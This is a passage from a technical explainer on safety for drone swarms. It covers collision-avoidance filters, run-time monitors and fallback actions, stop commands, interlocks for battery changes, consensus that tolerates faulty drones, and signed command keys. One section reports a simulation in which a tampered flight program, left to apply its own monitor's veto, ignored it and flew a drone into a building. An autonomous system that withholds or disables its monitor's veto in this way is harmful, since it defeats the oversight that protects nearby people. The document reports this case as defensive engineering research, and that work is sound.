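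The g-force exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's real response was more complicated than the model's. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. A larger weight for the backup would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. The example fleet has a planner instead of a pilot, so its designers could choose the larger weight. They should also expect small overshoots, though the metre they gained by rounding 9 up to 10 would absorb some of them.

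The lead author heads a company that develops this kind of safety software, so an independent test would be welcome. The limits were also fixed in place, whereas people and other aircraft move, and the team names collision avoidance with other aircraft as future work. A result from earlier tests may be more relevant to a drone fleet. A quadcopter under a similar filter, flying at over 100 km/h, stopped before it crossed a virtual fence.

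### Dividing a correction between drones

Twenty aircraft form 190 pairs, and each pair needs its own constraint. Pairing each aircraft with each of the three crew members adds another 60. A central computer could put all of these constraints into one quadratic program and correct every command together. Wang and colleagues begin with that design, but its computation and radio traffic grow with the swarm, so they also show how each robot can solve a smaller problem using only local information.

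Each pair of aircraft has to divide the permitted movement between them. Suppose aircraft must stay 5 metres apart, and two of them are 20 metres apart and flying at each other. With $h = d^2 - 5^2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, their speeds may total at most 4.7 m/s. If they can brake equally hard, each may fly at 2.3 m/s. Wang and colleagues divide the total in proportion to braking ability, so if one can brake twice as hard as the other, it gets about 3.1 m/s and the other gets 1.6 m/s. The aircraft that can brake harder also does more of the braking when the pair needs to slow down.

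They give three ways to split the condition. Two of them require each robot to know its neighbour's acceleration limit. The third needs only the robot's own data and what it can sense, which suits a fleet of mixed models. They tested the method in simulation and on four wheeled robots of two types. A companion paper, *Safe certificate-based maneuvers for teams of quadrotors using differential flatness* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017), reports experiments with quadcopters. Any such split fails if one drone doesn't satisfy its part of the condition.

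A person doesn't run the filter, so the aircraft must do all the avoiding. If the designers treated the technician as another drone that would do half the avoiding, an aircraft 12 metres away could approach at 0.46 m/s while the technician walked towards it at 1.5 m/s. They would close the gap at more than twice the permitted rate.

Minimizing the total correction can leave one vehicle with a disproportionate share of it. Corbin, Li and Rogers (2026), in *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences*, sent four small wheeled robots along paths on which one robot met each of the others in turn. With an ordinary quadratic program, that robot did 5.2 of the group's 10.7 radians of corrective turning.

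The robots then bid for the right to stay on course. Each robot bid more as it went through more encounters, and a payment rule made honest bidding its best strategy. The busy robot did half of the correction in its first encounter, 29% in its second and 8% in its third. Its total turning fell to 3.4 radians, while the group's total stayed almost the same. Other robots turned more to make up the difference, and one of them ended up turning slightly more than the busy one.

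Sharing the work matters in a drone fleet mainly because detours use battery power. An aircraft with a low battery could bid high and fly straight home. The auction should cover only the spacing between aircraft, since no bid should let an aircraft fly closer to a person. The robots in the test moved at 0.1 m/s, and Corbin and colleagues have not yet guaranteed that a robot can physically carry out the share the auction assigns it.

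### Deadlock

Two aircraft that need to swap places may fly straight at each other. The filter slows them as they get closer, but neither planner has commanded any sideways movement, so they hover 5 metres apart until their batteries run low. Neither has broken a safety constraint, but if they are blocking the landing area, several other aircraft will soon be circling low near the crew.

A traffic rule such as "pass on the right" resolves this case, but it may not be enough in a doorway or a crowded crossing. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) describes a method for such places in which each robot plans ahead and slightly changes its movement before any robot gets stuck. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) proposes an indicator that each robot uses to switch deadlock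 resolution on when needed and off afterwards. Early prevention seems better for aircraft with 20-minute batteries, but a fleet still needs a way out of deadlocks because no planner will predict them all.

### When no command satisfies every constraint

Suppose an aircraft hovers at head height midway between two people 24 metres apart, and both walk towards it at 1.5 m/s. The filter requires it to back away from each of them at 0.58 m/s, but it can't back away from both at once.

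The aircraft could escape by climbing. If it accelerated upwards at 5 m/s² after its half-second delay, it would stay just over 10 metres from both people. But the simple filter uses only how fast each distance is changing now, and climbing doesn't change either distance at first, so the filter finds no permitted command. A filter that simulates a backup climb, as Guardrails simulates a turn, would find the escape.

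In some cases there really is no escape, and the filter must break a constraint. For the example fleet, these could give way, from first to last:

1. the planner's command, including formation and schedule;
2. limits that protect only equipment, such as the spacing between aircraft over empty ground;
3. limits that protect people less directly, such as the spacing between aircraft above a person or the 5-second limit on flying over the crew;
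4. the minimum distance from every person.

The aircraft's physical limits aren't on the list because no software can relax them.

To enforce the order, the filter solves several small problems in turn, starting with the highest-priority constraint. It finds the smallest possible breach of the required distance from people, which is usually zero, and holds that value fixed. It then minimises breaches of the next group of constraints without increasing the first breach, and continues down the order. It looks for the command closest to the planner's only after it has dealt with every group.

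Combining the constraints into a single weighted problem would be faster to solve but would not keep their order of priority. Suppose a technician is 10 metres from an aircraft and walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, and a second aircraft, which has lost contact, is hovering 5 metres behind the first. The first aircraft must back away at 1.5 m/s to protect the technician, but must not back away at all if it is to keep its spacing. If the filter minimises the squared breaches with equal weights, the aircraft backs away at 0.75 m/s. If the technician's constraint has nine times the weight, it backs away at 1.35 m/s, and the technician still gains on it. Solving for the constraints in order of priority gives the full 1.5 m/s. The aircraft might then hit its neighbour, but the collision would happen about 10 metres from the technician.

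When the constraints protecting two people conflict, the filter should minimise the larger of the two breaches, because everyone's safety counts equally. It should also alert the operators whenever it relaxes a limit that protects people.

### Shields for discrete choices

Some commands are choices from a list, such as which pad to land on or whether to enter a corridor. A filter that trims speeds can't correct these commands because they can't be adjusted by degrees. A shield instead checks each choice against a safety rule and replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one.

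The original shields used responses computed before deployment for every possible situation, which is infeasible for a swarm. Twenty drones on a 50-by-50 grid have about $10^{68}$ possible arrangements. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019) reports that computing one central shield becomes impractical with more than four vehicles on a 5-by-5 grid.

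One method gives each vehicle its own small shield, which acts only when nearby vehicles' planned paths conflict. The vehicle with the lowest priority looks for a new path around the others. If it finds none, it may make other vehicles move aside, but never the one with the highest priority. A vehicle drops in priority once it reaches its goal, so every vehicle eventually gets a turn. The method assumes that a vehicle can wait in place, which a quadcopter can do but a fixed-wing aircraft can't.

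Raju and colleagues prove that a vehicle is delayed by at most $N^2\ell$ steps, where $N$ is the number of vehicles and $\ell$ is how many steps ahead they look. For twenty vehicles looking five steps ahead, the limit is 2,000 steps. At one step a second, that is 33 minutes, longer than the 20 minutes the batteries last. A real fleet might never be delayed that long, but a proof of eventual progress may not be enough for an aircraft, whose battery could run out first.

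In simulations, resolving a conflict among twenty vehicles took between 0.4 and 8.4 seconds on an ordinary computer. An aircraft flying at 15 m/s covers 126 metres in 8.4 seconds. Newer hardware and faster code would help, but it makes sense to use a shield for decisions made well ahead and a barrier filter for the last few seconds. To protect people, the designers would mark the squares around each person as forbidden and let no vehicle's priority override that.

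### Swarms of thousands

In *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control*, Gao, Pascual and colleagues (2026) treat the swarm as a cloud with a density at every point. This avoids handling each pair of drones, which would mean 499,500 pairs in a swarm of a thousand. A barrier condition limits the density, for example by capping how much of the cloud may be inside a forbidden area. Each drone can estimate the density around it from its neighbours' positions and adjust its own velocity.

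In simulations, the cloud flowed around a square obstacle and spread out where a cap applied. Some drones couldn't reach a crowded destination because the cap kept them apart. The mathematics assumes that every drone can set its velocity directly and that a permitted solution always exists, so it doesn't solve the problems with braking and conflicting constraints.

The guarantee is also only probabilistic. A drone picked at random is outside the forbidden area with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, so if $\varepsilon$ is 1%, an average of up to ten drones in a thousand may be inside. The spacing rule applies to a random pair, so with the same $\varepsilon$ almost 5,000 of the pairs in that swarm may be too close together. A smaller $\varepsilon$ tightens both limits, but this is still a method for managing congestion. If the forbidden area is the space around a technician, every drone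 that could reach it also needs its own 10-metre constraint.

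## Monitors, fallback actions and stop commands

A safety filter corrects the planner's commands but leaves the planner in control. That isn't enough when the planner has frozen, a motor is failing or the aircraft can't determine its position. In run-time assurance, a simple, trusted monitor handles these cases by switching control from the complex, untrusted planner to a fallback controller, which carries out a basic action such as hovering or landing.

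### How control changes hands

The planner flies the aircraft almost all the time. Many times a second, the monitor compares the aircraft's state with a threshold, and if the state crosses it, a switch disconnects the planner and connects the fallback controller. In the example fleet, an aircraft flying at 15 m/s must start braking 40 metres from a person to stop 10 metres away, so the monitor's threshold at that speed is 40 metres. If the planner is still flying the aircraft toward the technician at full speed at that distance, the fallback controller brakes and the aircraft hovers 10 metres from the technician.

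Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University described this design in 1996 as the Simplex architecture. An older way to guard against failure is to run several copies of a component, but *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies remain vulnerable to design faults they share. If a bug in the planner steers a drone toward the technician, every copy of the planner will make the same mistake. In Simplex, the fallback controller is a different and much simpler program. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't have to match the planner's abilities. A controller that can only brake and hover can't search for a lost hiker, but engineers can check it thoroughly.

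The standards body ASTM published F3269, a run-time assurance standard for drones, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), adds an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor uses them, for example by rejecting a compass reading above 360 degrees. It also separates the monitor's threshold from the outer limit. Crossing the threshold (40 metres here) starts a fallback, but crossing the outer limit (10 metres) means the run-time assurance has failed.

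The standard requires designers to work out where both the monitor and a fallback are effective, and to use the system only there. If the example fleet's cameras can detect a person only within 30 metres at dusk, the monitor reacts too late to stop an aircraft flying at 15 m/s, even if its brakes work perfectly. The fleet would have to slow to about 11.8 m/s.

ASTM also advises designers to prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly between the planner and the fallback. A common remedy is to return control to the planner at a wider distance than the one that triggered the fallback, such as 12 metres if the fallback triggered at 10.

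The standard allows a person to be the planner or the fallback. In its example of a fighter that automatically avoids the ground, the pilot is the untrusted part, because a disoriented pilot may not react in time. An operator watching twenty aircraft would make a poor fallback because they might also react too late.

### Where to put the switch

The switch has to be outside the software that it restrains. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation of two drones and a ground vehicle. The program that turns tasks into flight commands was replaced with a tampered version that flew a drone at a building. When the tampered program was also responsible for applying the monitor's veto, it didn't apply it, and the drone hit the building at 4.94 m/s in all ten runs. When a separate program blocked the forbidden commands, the drone stopped about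 5.9 metres short of the building in all ten runs. Ten successes are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 28%, but the difference between the two arrangements is unlikely to be due to chance.

The monitor also needs its own clock, because it uses the time to check whether sensor readings are out of date. In the simulation, a clock stuck at zero caused the monitor to ground a healthy vehicle, while a clock frozen at a plausible time kept it from detecting that a sensor had stopped sending data. The second fault is more dangerous for a technician, because the last reading might have shown an empty site.

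During an earlier trial, a software defect sent both simulated drones after the same target and they collided. Each drone's proximity sensor was a single forward-pointing beam, but the drones had approached each other from above, below and the side. The monitor reacted after the impact, but its only fallback was to hold position, which can't turn an overturned drone upright.

### The Mälardalen University design

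Giacomossi and colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden designed a monitor that runs on separate hardware and has its own data line to the flight computers, so a flood of messages on the main network can't block its commands. Inside the monitor, one channel issues commands and another checks them.

The design starts from hazard targets for a search over a sparsely populated area:

| Hazard | Highest rate per flight hour |
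|---|---|
| Several drones collide with one another or the ground | 10⁻⁹ |
| An unauthorised person controls the swarm | 10⁻⁹ |
| One drone crashes out of control | 10⁻⁷ |
| The command link fails | 10⁻⁵ |
| The swarm misses the person it is searching for | 10⁻³ |

The monitor summarises each drone's condition in a "health vector" with three entries, for navigation, propulsion and communication. Each entry is nominal, degraded or failed. Three contracts connect faults to the entries and to an action:

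| Contract | What triggers it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | A motor's speed differs too much from its command, or battery voltage is too low | Degraded; the monitor limits the drone's speed |
| Navigation | The satellites' positions in the sky are too poor for an accurate fix | Failed; the drone lands |
| Communication | Messages from the swarm stop for too long, or the signal is too weak | Failed; the drone returns to base |

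If one motor weakens, the vector becomes (nominal, degraded, nominal), and the drone sends it to the others. Their planners then rule out giving that drone agile tasks. It can still take an easier job, such as hovering high up as a radio relay. This keeps the mission going, but landing the drone would be safer for people underneath. None of the three contracts depends on where people are.

The monitor has to act before a motor fault tips the drone too far to recover. For their example, a 10 kg drone with six motors, Giacomossi and colleagues assume that the thrust on one side exceeds the other by 60 N, on an arm 0.5 metres long. With a moment of inertia of 0.25 kg·m², the drone's rotation accelerates at

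$$\frac{60 \times 0.5}{0.25} = 120 \text{ rad/s}^2.$$

It reaches their limit of 30 degrees (0.524 radians) after

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.524}{120}} \approx 0.093 \text{ seconds.}$$

They allow 100 milliseconds, half to detect the fault and half to respond, so by their own figures the response comes 7 milliseconds too late. By then the drone would have tilted about 34 degrees and would still be rotating. Even if the controller could apply an equal and opposite torque, it would have to start within about 66 milliseconds to stop the rotation at 30 degrees.

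Most faults would be less severe than this. In the scenario they trace step by step, one motor loses 40% of its thrust. In a hover, each motor supplies about 16 N, so the imbalance is at most 6.5 N and the drone takes about 280 milliseconds to reach 30 degrees. The 100-millisecond allowance is ample for that fault but not for the worst case that was supposed to justify it.

### How many faults the monitor must catch

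Coverage, in the reliability model that Giacomossi and colleagues use, is the share of dangerous flight-computer faults that the monitor catches. They assume that the computer develops such a fault at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and that the monitor itself fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. If $C$ is the coverage, the drone meets its crash target when

$$10^{-4}(1 - C) + 10^{-8} < 10^{-7}.$$

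This gives $C > 0.9991$, so the monitor must miss fewer than 9 faults in 10,000. A monitor that caught 99% of faults would leave a crash rate ten times the target. To show with 95% confidence that $C$ exceeds 0.9991, engineers would have to inject about 3,300 representative faults, and the monitor would have to catch every one.

The model leaves out the chance that a drone suffers another failure on its way home. The paper puts this chance at no more than 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for a ten-minute return and calls it "below the Hazardous threshold" of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The figure is 170 times the threshold, and a probability can't be compared directly with an hourly rate. Multiplying the probability by the 10⁻⁴ hourly rate of first faults gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is small enough to ignore, so the conclusion still holds. But a damaged drone that stays up for an hour as a radio relay is exposed to a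 second failure for six times as long.

A more serious error is that the paper checks the risk from corrupted flight paths against 10⁻⁷ per hour, although its target for a collision between drones is 10⁻⁹. To meet the stricter target with coverage of 0.9991, the coordination software would have to send a dangerous path no more than about once in 900,000 hours. The drones' other avoidance systems would prevent some collisions, but the paper doesn't calculate how many.

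Nobody has built or flown this design. The model assumes that the monitor and the mission computer fail independently, but a shared power supply could make both fail at once. The extra hardware suits drones above 10 kg, so the example fleet's 5 kg aircraft would need something lighter.

### No fallback is safe everywhere

ASTM requires a priority scheme when a monitor can choose between several fallbacks, and suggests picking the one with the lowest risk. The risk depends on where people are:

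| Fallback | Person below | Person beside |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | In danger if a motor fails or the battery runs out | Safe at a distance while the aircraft holds its position |
| Land | Propellers come down on them | Propellers pass at head height |
| Return | Safe once the aircraft has left | In danger if they are near the route or return point |
| Idle (motors at lowest power) | Aircraft falls on them | Propellers on the ground can still cut; a boat drifts |
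| Cut power | Aircraft falls on them | Safest choice on the ground; in the air, the aircraft may drift as it falls |

Whether to cut the power depends on an aircraft's height as much as its position. If one of the 5 kg aircraft is hovering 1.5 metres up and an operator's sleeve is about to catch in a propeller, cutting the power may be the best choice. The aircraft would land with about 74 joules of energy and could break a foot, but the propellers would slow down. From 60 metres, the same command could make it hit someone with as much as 2,900 joules.

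An aircraft that has lost its position fix can usually keep itself level, but it drifts with the wind as it lands. Descending from 60 metres at 2 m/s takes 30 seconds, and in a 5 m/s wind the aircraft could drift as far as 150 metres. Doubling the rate of descent would halve the drift but give people less time to move out of the way. A downward-facing camera that tracks the ground could prevent the drift if there is enough light.

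For the example fleet, a sensible default in the air is to brake, hover for a few seconds and then fly to a reserved landing pad. An aircraft that can't determine its position should land immediately unless it detects somebody underneath. Cutting power in flight should be a last resort for an out-of-control aircraft, and is better done early, before the aircraft reaches people or gains height. On the ground, the motors should lose power whenever the monitor detects a fault.

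### When twenty aircraft fall back at once

A jammed radio channel can trigger fallbacks in twenty drones at once, whereas a fault in one aircraft triggers only one. In the Mälardalen design, the drones can keep working together if they lose the ground station, but any drone that loses contact with the swarm returns to base. If jamming cuts all their links, they all return at the same time.

A fallback action that is correct for one drone can still contribute to a collision with another. The ASTM standard assumes a single run-time assurance system, and allows several only if they don't compete to control the same output. Twenty drones satisfy that condition because each monitor controls only its own drone's motors, but the drones still fly in the same airspace. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes a similar problem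 in swarm missions, where a violation can be spread across several vehicles, so no monitor on a single vehicle can detect it. In the Melbourne accident, some drones were holding position while others returned or landed.

Giacomossi and colleagues propose giving each returning drone its own altitude, based on its identification number. If the example fleet used levels 5 metres apart, starting at 20 metres, the highest would be at 115 metres, just below the US limit of about 122 metres. But each aircraft's position may be wrong by 3 metres, so two aircraft on neighbouring levels could collide. Levels 7 metres apart would cover both errors, but only fifteen would fit below the limit, so the other five aircraft would have to land somewhere else.

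Aircraft also have to pass through one another's levels to reach their own, so they should change height before they start moving sideways, while they are still spread out over the site.

Separate altitudes don't help at the landing site, where all the aircraft have to come down. If they share one pad and each landing takes 30 seconds, the last one lands after ten minutes. The technician normally changes one battery a minute, so at any moment the aircraft have between about one and twenty minutes of power left. Landing in order of remaining power would bring them all down in time, but going by identification number could put an aircraft with one minute of power last.

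Without radio contact, the aircraft can't coordinate a landing queue, so it is simpler to assign each one its own pad before takeoff. Twenty pads in a grid, 8 metres apart, take up 24 by 32 metres. A 10-metre margin on every side to keep people clear brings that to 44 by 52 metres. The grid should be away from the launch area, because the operators stand and the technician works there.

### Stop commands and lost links

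"Stop" can mean hover, land or cut the motors, which have very different results. Operators need a separate control for each, and should be able to send each command to one aircraft or to all of them. Holding every aircraft in place is a reasonable emergency command. Cutting power to every aircraft in flight would make all twenty fall, so that control needs a cover and a second action to confirm the command.

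The hold command should also work without preparation, so if no drones are selected, it should go to the whole fleet. The Melbourne pilot's first attempt failed because he had not selected any.

A human stop command comes too late to replace the monitor. An aircraft at top speed covers 30 metres in the two seconds an operator takes to notice a problem and press the button, and it needs another 30 metres to stop.

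A stop command also fails if the radio does. The remedy suggested for Hamilton's armed drone works here too. The aircraft continues its mission only while it receives a regular message from the operator. The designers must decide how many missed messages to tolerate. With one message a second to each of the twenty aircraft and 1% of messages lost, stopping at every loss would cause about 720 unnecessary stops an hour. Waiting for three consecutive losses cuts that to about one in 14 hours, if the losses are independent, but an aircraft at top speed covers 45 metres in those three seconds. Losses tend to come in bursts, so the designers should measure them on the site.

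### Protecting hands during battery changes

The physical interlock that disconnects the motors could be an arming plug, a removable connector that completes the circuit between battery and motors. The technician pulls the plug out before touching the aircraft and keeps it in a pocket, so nobody else's command can start a propeller.

Restarting should require two people. The technician inserts the plug and walks away. An operator who can see that the area is clear then enters the number painted on the aircraft and sends the arming command, which expires after 30 seconds if the motors haven't started.

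Suppose the technician forgets to remove the plug in 1 of every 1,000 changes, and an operator arms the wrong aircraft equally often. If the mistakes are independent, both happen in one change in a million, which is still 60 times too often for the hazard table. If the technician's hand is in the path of a propeller only 1% of the time, the injury rate falls to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which meets the limit. But people who are tired or in a hurry make both mistakes more often. A mechanism that holds the battery in place until the plug is removed would be better than relying on memory.

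Each aircraft should also show its mode to people standing next to it, which it could do with a light driven by the power sensor at the motors. The light should be on only when the motors are disconnected, and designers should tell the crew to treat an unlit aircraft as dangerous, so that a broken bulb doesn't make a live aircraft look safe.

The operators' screen needs alarms as well as displays. ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) draws that lesson from the Melbourne accident and adds that crews need to know their system's functions.

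### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The DARPA commanders, who each supervised about 100 real and simulated vehicles, were overloaded in 3.2% of estimates. Julie Adams says in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that they crossed the overload threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time. That may be acceptable for the mission, but in three minutes without effective supervision, the example fleet's technician would change three batteries.

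Average workload is also a poor guide to emergencies. If each aircraft in the example fleet needs 30 seconds of attention every ten minutes, twenty aircraft would keep one operator busy all the time, or two operators half the time. If all twenty need attention at once, two operators would take five minutes to deal with them. About five aircraft would run out of power in that time if they waited for instructions, so no fallback should depend on an operator's reply.

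Better interfaces may let one person handle more vehicles. BAE Systems' *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026) claims that the company's controller lets one operator direct a swarm in ordinary spoken or written language, but gives no workload measurements to support this.

### Enforcing coordination in hardware

Most of these protections work on one vehicle at a time. In *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026) propose enforcing some of the rules between vehicles in hardware too. They would use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Planning would stay in software, and separate safety circuits would still limit the motors.

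The chip would handle short digital records containing details such as the sender, the time, an expiry time and a priority. It would release a joint action only if the required records arrived within a set period and, where necessary, included a human's approval. In the example fleet, it could allow a launch only if the technician and an operator had both confirmed within the previous 30 seconds that the pads were clear.

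In the simulation with two drones and a ground vehicle, a software version of similar rules blocked the mission in all 60 runs in which the evidence was contradictory or out of date, or the supervisor had refused permission. Expiry times also limit how long a supervisor can take to decide. The mission always went ahead when approval came within ten seconds of the simulated threat being confirmed, but never when it came after 20 seconds, because the evidence had expired.

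The hardware proposal has no prototype or measurements. It leaves open how much information the records must contain, how to stop some vehicles from always going first, and how to change the rules when vehicles join or leave. The chip would also have to wait for radio messages, so predictable circuits wouldn't make the whole swarm predictable.

Another unsolved problem is deciding when one vehicle's emergency should stop the others. In the current architecture, if a safeguard makes one vehicle abort its task, the rest carry on. An aircraft that found an unexpected person on the site would therefore stop while the other nineteen kept flying. But if every abort spread to the whole fleet, one faulty proximity sensor could send all twenty aircraft back towards the crew.

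## Faulty and hijacked members of the swarm

Filters that keep aircraft apart work only if every member of the swarm reports its true position, does its share of each correction and takes orders only from the crew. A broken sensor, a software bug or an intruder can cause an aircraft to fail any of these conditions. Other aircraft may then collide with the compromised one even though they follow their own rules correctly.

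In the earlier example, two aircraft fly towards each other, each limited to 2.3 m/s when they are 20 metres apart. If one reports that it is 20 metres away when it is only 8 metres away, the other keeps flying at 2.3 m/s, although its share of the permitted speed at that distance is 0.6 m/s. If the first aircraft instead reports its position correctly but exceeds the limit and flies at 8 m/s, the second slows to a stop as the gap shrinks to the 5-metre minimum, then backs away far too slowly to avoid a collision.

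An outsider who controls only an aircraft's planner can do less harm, because the filter still corrects the planner's commands. If the outsider can also change the filter, none of that aircraft's limits are reliable. The filter and monitor should therefore run on hardware that no radio message can reprogram.

Some efficient designs depend even more on each member. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) describes an auction that divides the collision constraints among the vehicles, so that each enforces only some of them. If the example fleet assigned each of its 190 pairs to one aircraft, each aircraft would enforce nine or ten constraints. If one aircraft failed, no other would enforce the constraints assigned to it.

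### Agreeing on a number despite false reports

A swarm often has to agree on a number, such as a common height. The simplest method is for each drone to average its own value with its neighbours' values, over and over. But one drone that never changes its value can then pull all the others to it, as LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, point out. They propose that each drone discard the most extreme values first. If the designers want to tolerate $F$ bad neighbours, each drone does the following in every round:

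1. It sorts the values it has received.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the $F$ highest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages what is left with its own value.

Suppose nine aircraft are choosing a height and $F$ is 2. One aircraft's own value is 60 metres. It receives 57, 58, 59, 61, 62 and 63 from honest neighbours, and 5 from each of two faulty ones. The plain average of all nine is 47.8 metres. If the faulty aircraft kept sending 5, plain averaging would bring the others below 10 metres after ten rounds, dangerously close to the crew. Under the new rule, the aircraft discards both 5s as well as 62 and 63, and the remaining values average 59 metres.

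The rule discards some honest data, since 62 and 63 were genuine. A bad member can still influence the result within the range of the honest starting values. In a simulated network of 14 nodes, LeBlanc and colleagues found that one malicious node could steer the others to any value in that range, but not outside it. Every height that an honest aircraft might propose therefore has to be safe.

Discarding outlying reports would be dangerous when the reports are about people. If only one aircraft can see the technician behind a van, the others would discard its report as an outlier. The fleet should instead act on any single sighting and never cancel it because another aircraft reports that nobody is there.

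### How many links the fleet needs

The method can fail even when no drone is faulty or hijacked. LeBlanc and colleagues give the example of two groups of four drones, where each drone is linked to the other three in its own group and to two in the other group. Suppose one group starts at 40 metres and the other at 60. With $F = 2$, every drone discards both values from the other group as extreme, so the groups never agree.

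To rule this out, they define a property called robustness. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of drones, at least one group contains a drone with $r$ or more neighbours outside its group. They prove that a $(2F+1)$-robust network reaches agreement if no honest drone has more than $F$ bad neighbours and each bad drone sends the same value to everyone.

For $F = 2$, the network must be 5-robust. The robustness of a network of $n$ drones is at most $n/2$, rounded up, and it reaches that maximum when every drone is linked to every other. Eight drones can therefore be at most 4-robust, so the fleet needs at least nine. Nine fully linked drones have 36 links, and the network stays 5-robust after losing any three links. Losing four can break the condition, for example if all four belong to the same drone.

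The condition is sufficient but stricter than a fully linked fleet needs. Other theorems in the same paper imply that a fully linked fleet of five drones can tolerate two bad members that send everyone the same value, and that a fully linked fleet of seven can tolerate two that send different values to different neighbours.

Checking robustness directly is slow, because twenty aircraft form about 1.7 billion pairs of groups. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, prove that a network is robust enough if each honest robot has at least $F + n/2$ neighbours, with $n/2$ rounded down. In the example fleet with $F = 2$, each honest aircraft needs 12 of the other 19 as neighbours. Their controller keeps enough neighbours within radio range, but this requirement limits how far a search fleet can spread out. They tested the controller in simulation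 and assumed that bad robots send false data but otherwise fly normally.

If an aircraft has too few links, the guarantee no longer applies. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) reports that the behavior of such networks is still poorly understood and offers a method that lets at least part of the group agree. The example fleet could simply hold its last agreed height.

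### Signed commands and separate keys

A digital signature is a code that a sender computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and whether it has changed since. Each command also needs a time or a serial number, so that drones can reject an old command that someone has recorded and sent again.

Many drones don't have this protection. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) describes MAVLink, the message protocol that the two main open-source autopilots use. Its first version doesn't authenticate messages. The second has optional signing, but every device shares one secret key. Anyone who extracted that key from a captured drone could sign commands as the operator, and the crew could not shut that drone out without changing the key on all the others.

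It is better to give each person and aircraft a separate key, and to limit what each key can do:

| Key | While the motors have power | While the motors are disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's | Assign tasks; hold, land or return | Load a mission |
| Builder's | Hold only | Change software and settings |
| Aircraft's | Report positions and sightings; bid for tasks | Report faults |

The technician can use the builder's key to order a hold because they may be the first to see something go wrong. Neither person can use their key to shorten the 10-metre distance in flight. The main drawback is that a technician who finds a wrong setting has to wait for the aircraft to land before correcting it.

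Signing every message also takes bandwidth and computing time. In *Hybrid MAC Protocol with Integrated Multi-Layered Security for Resource-Constrained UAV Swarm Communications* (2025), each signature is 64 bytes long and takes a small processor 3.5 milliseconds to check. If each aircraft in the example fleet broadcast its position ten times a second, the signatures alone would add about 102 kilobits a second to the shared channel, while MAVLink radios typically carry between 19 and 250 kilobits a second. Each aircraft would also spend two-thirds of that processor's time checking signatures. At two broadcasts a second, these figures would fall to about 20 kilobits a second and 13%.

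Checking a signature adds little delay compared with the radio. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports an eight-vehicle flight test in which broadcasts took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on average. An aircraft flying at 15 m/s covers 9 metres in 0.6 seconds, but only about 5 centimetres during a signature check.

Creating a signature can take much longer. *TBRD* (2025) reports cutting this time from 1.2 seconds to 10 milliseconds and halving the extra data by having the sender reveal each key only after sending the message. Receivers have to wait for the key before they can check the message, so the method suits position reports better than stop commands.

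### Removing a captured drone

The operators shut out a captured drone by broadcasting a signed notice that its key is no longer valid. An aircraft that is out of contact will miss the notice, so each key also needs an expiry time. In the example fleet, the technician could load a new certificate at every battery change. The certificate is a signed statement that the aircraft's key is valid. If certificates last 25 minutes, a captured aircraft can fool the others for at most 25 minutes.

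A secure element, a chip that resists attempts to read its secrets, makes the key harder to extract. Akram, Markantonakis and colleagues (2017), in *Security, Privacy and Safety Evaluation of Dynamic and Static Fleets of Drones*, describe an earlier proposal to put one in every drone of a fleet. They also found that some published security schemes for fleets did not address capture.

Some researchers let the swarm decide which robots to remove, but this can exclude honest ones. In one experiment in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), a swarm that began with 12 robots kept receiving new ones, each with a 50% chance of being bad. The swarm removed bad robots but also many honest ones. One reason was a rule against collusion that flagged any robot whose estimate was very close to the swarm's average. As the honest robots' estimates converged,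 the rule began to flag them too.

Revoking a drone's key also leaves the drone itself in the air. The others should ignore its messages but continue to avoid it.

### Checking a neighbour's position

A signature doesn't stop a compromised drone from sending false data under its own name. Other drones can detect some of this by comparing the data with their own sensor readings.

The example fleet could compare a neighbour's reported position with a camera's estimate only roughly. The reported position may be off by 3 metres and the camera's estimate by 5, and the neighbour may have flown 9 metres since it sent the report. Even if the neighbour is neither faulty nor hijacked, the two positions could therefore differ by 17 metres, more than three times the spacing between aircraft. If each report included a time and a velocity, the receiver could predict the neighbour's movement and reduce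 the tolerance for such differences to about 9 metres. False positions within the tolerance would still pass, so the filter should use the shorter of the reported and measured distances.

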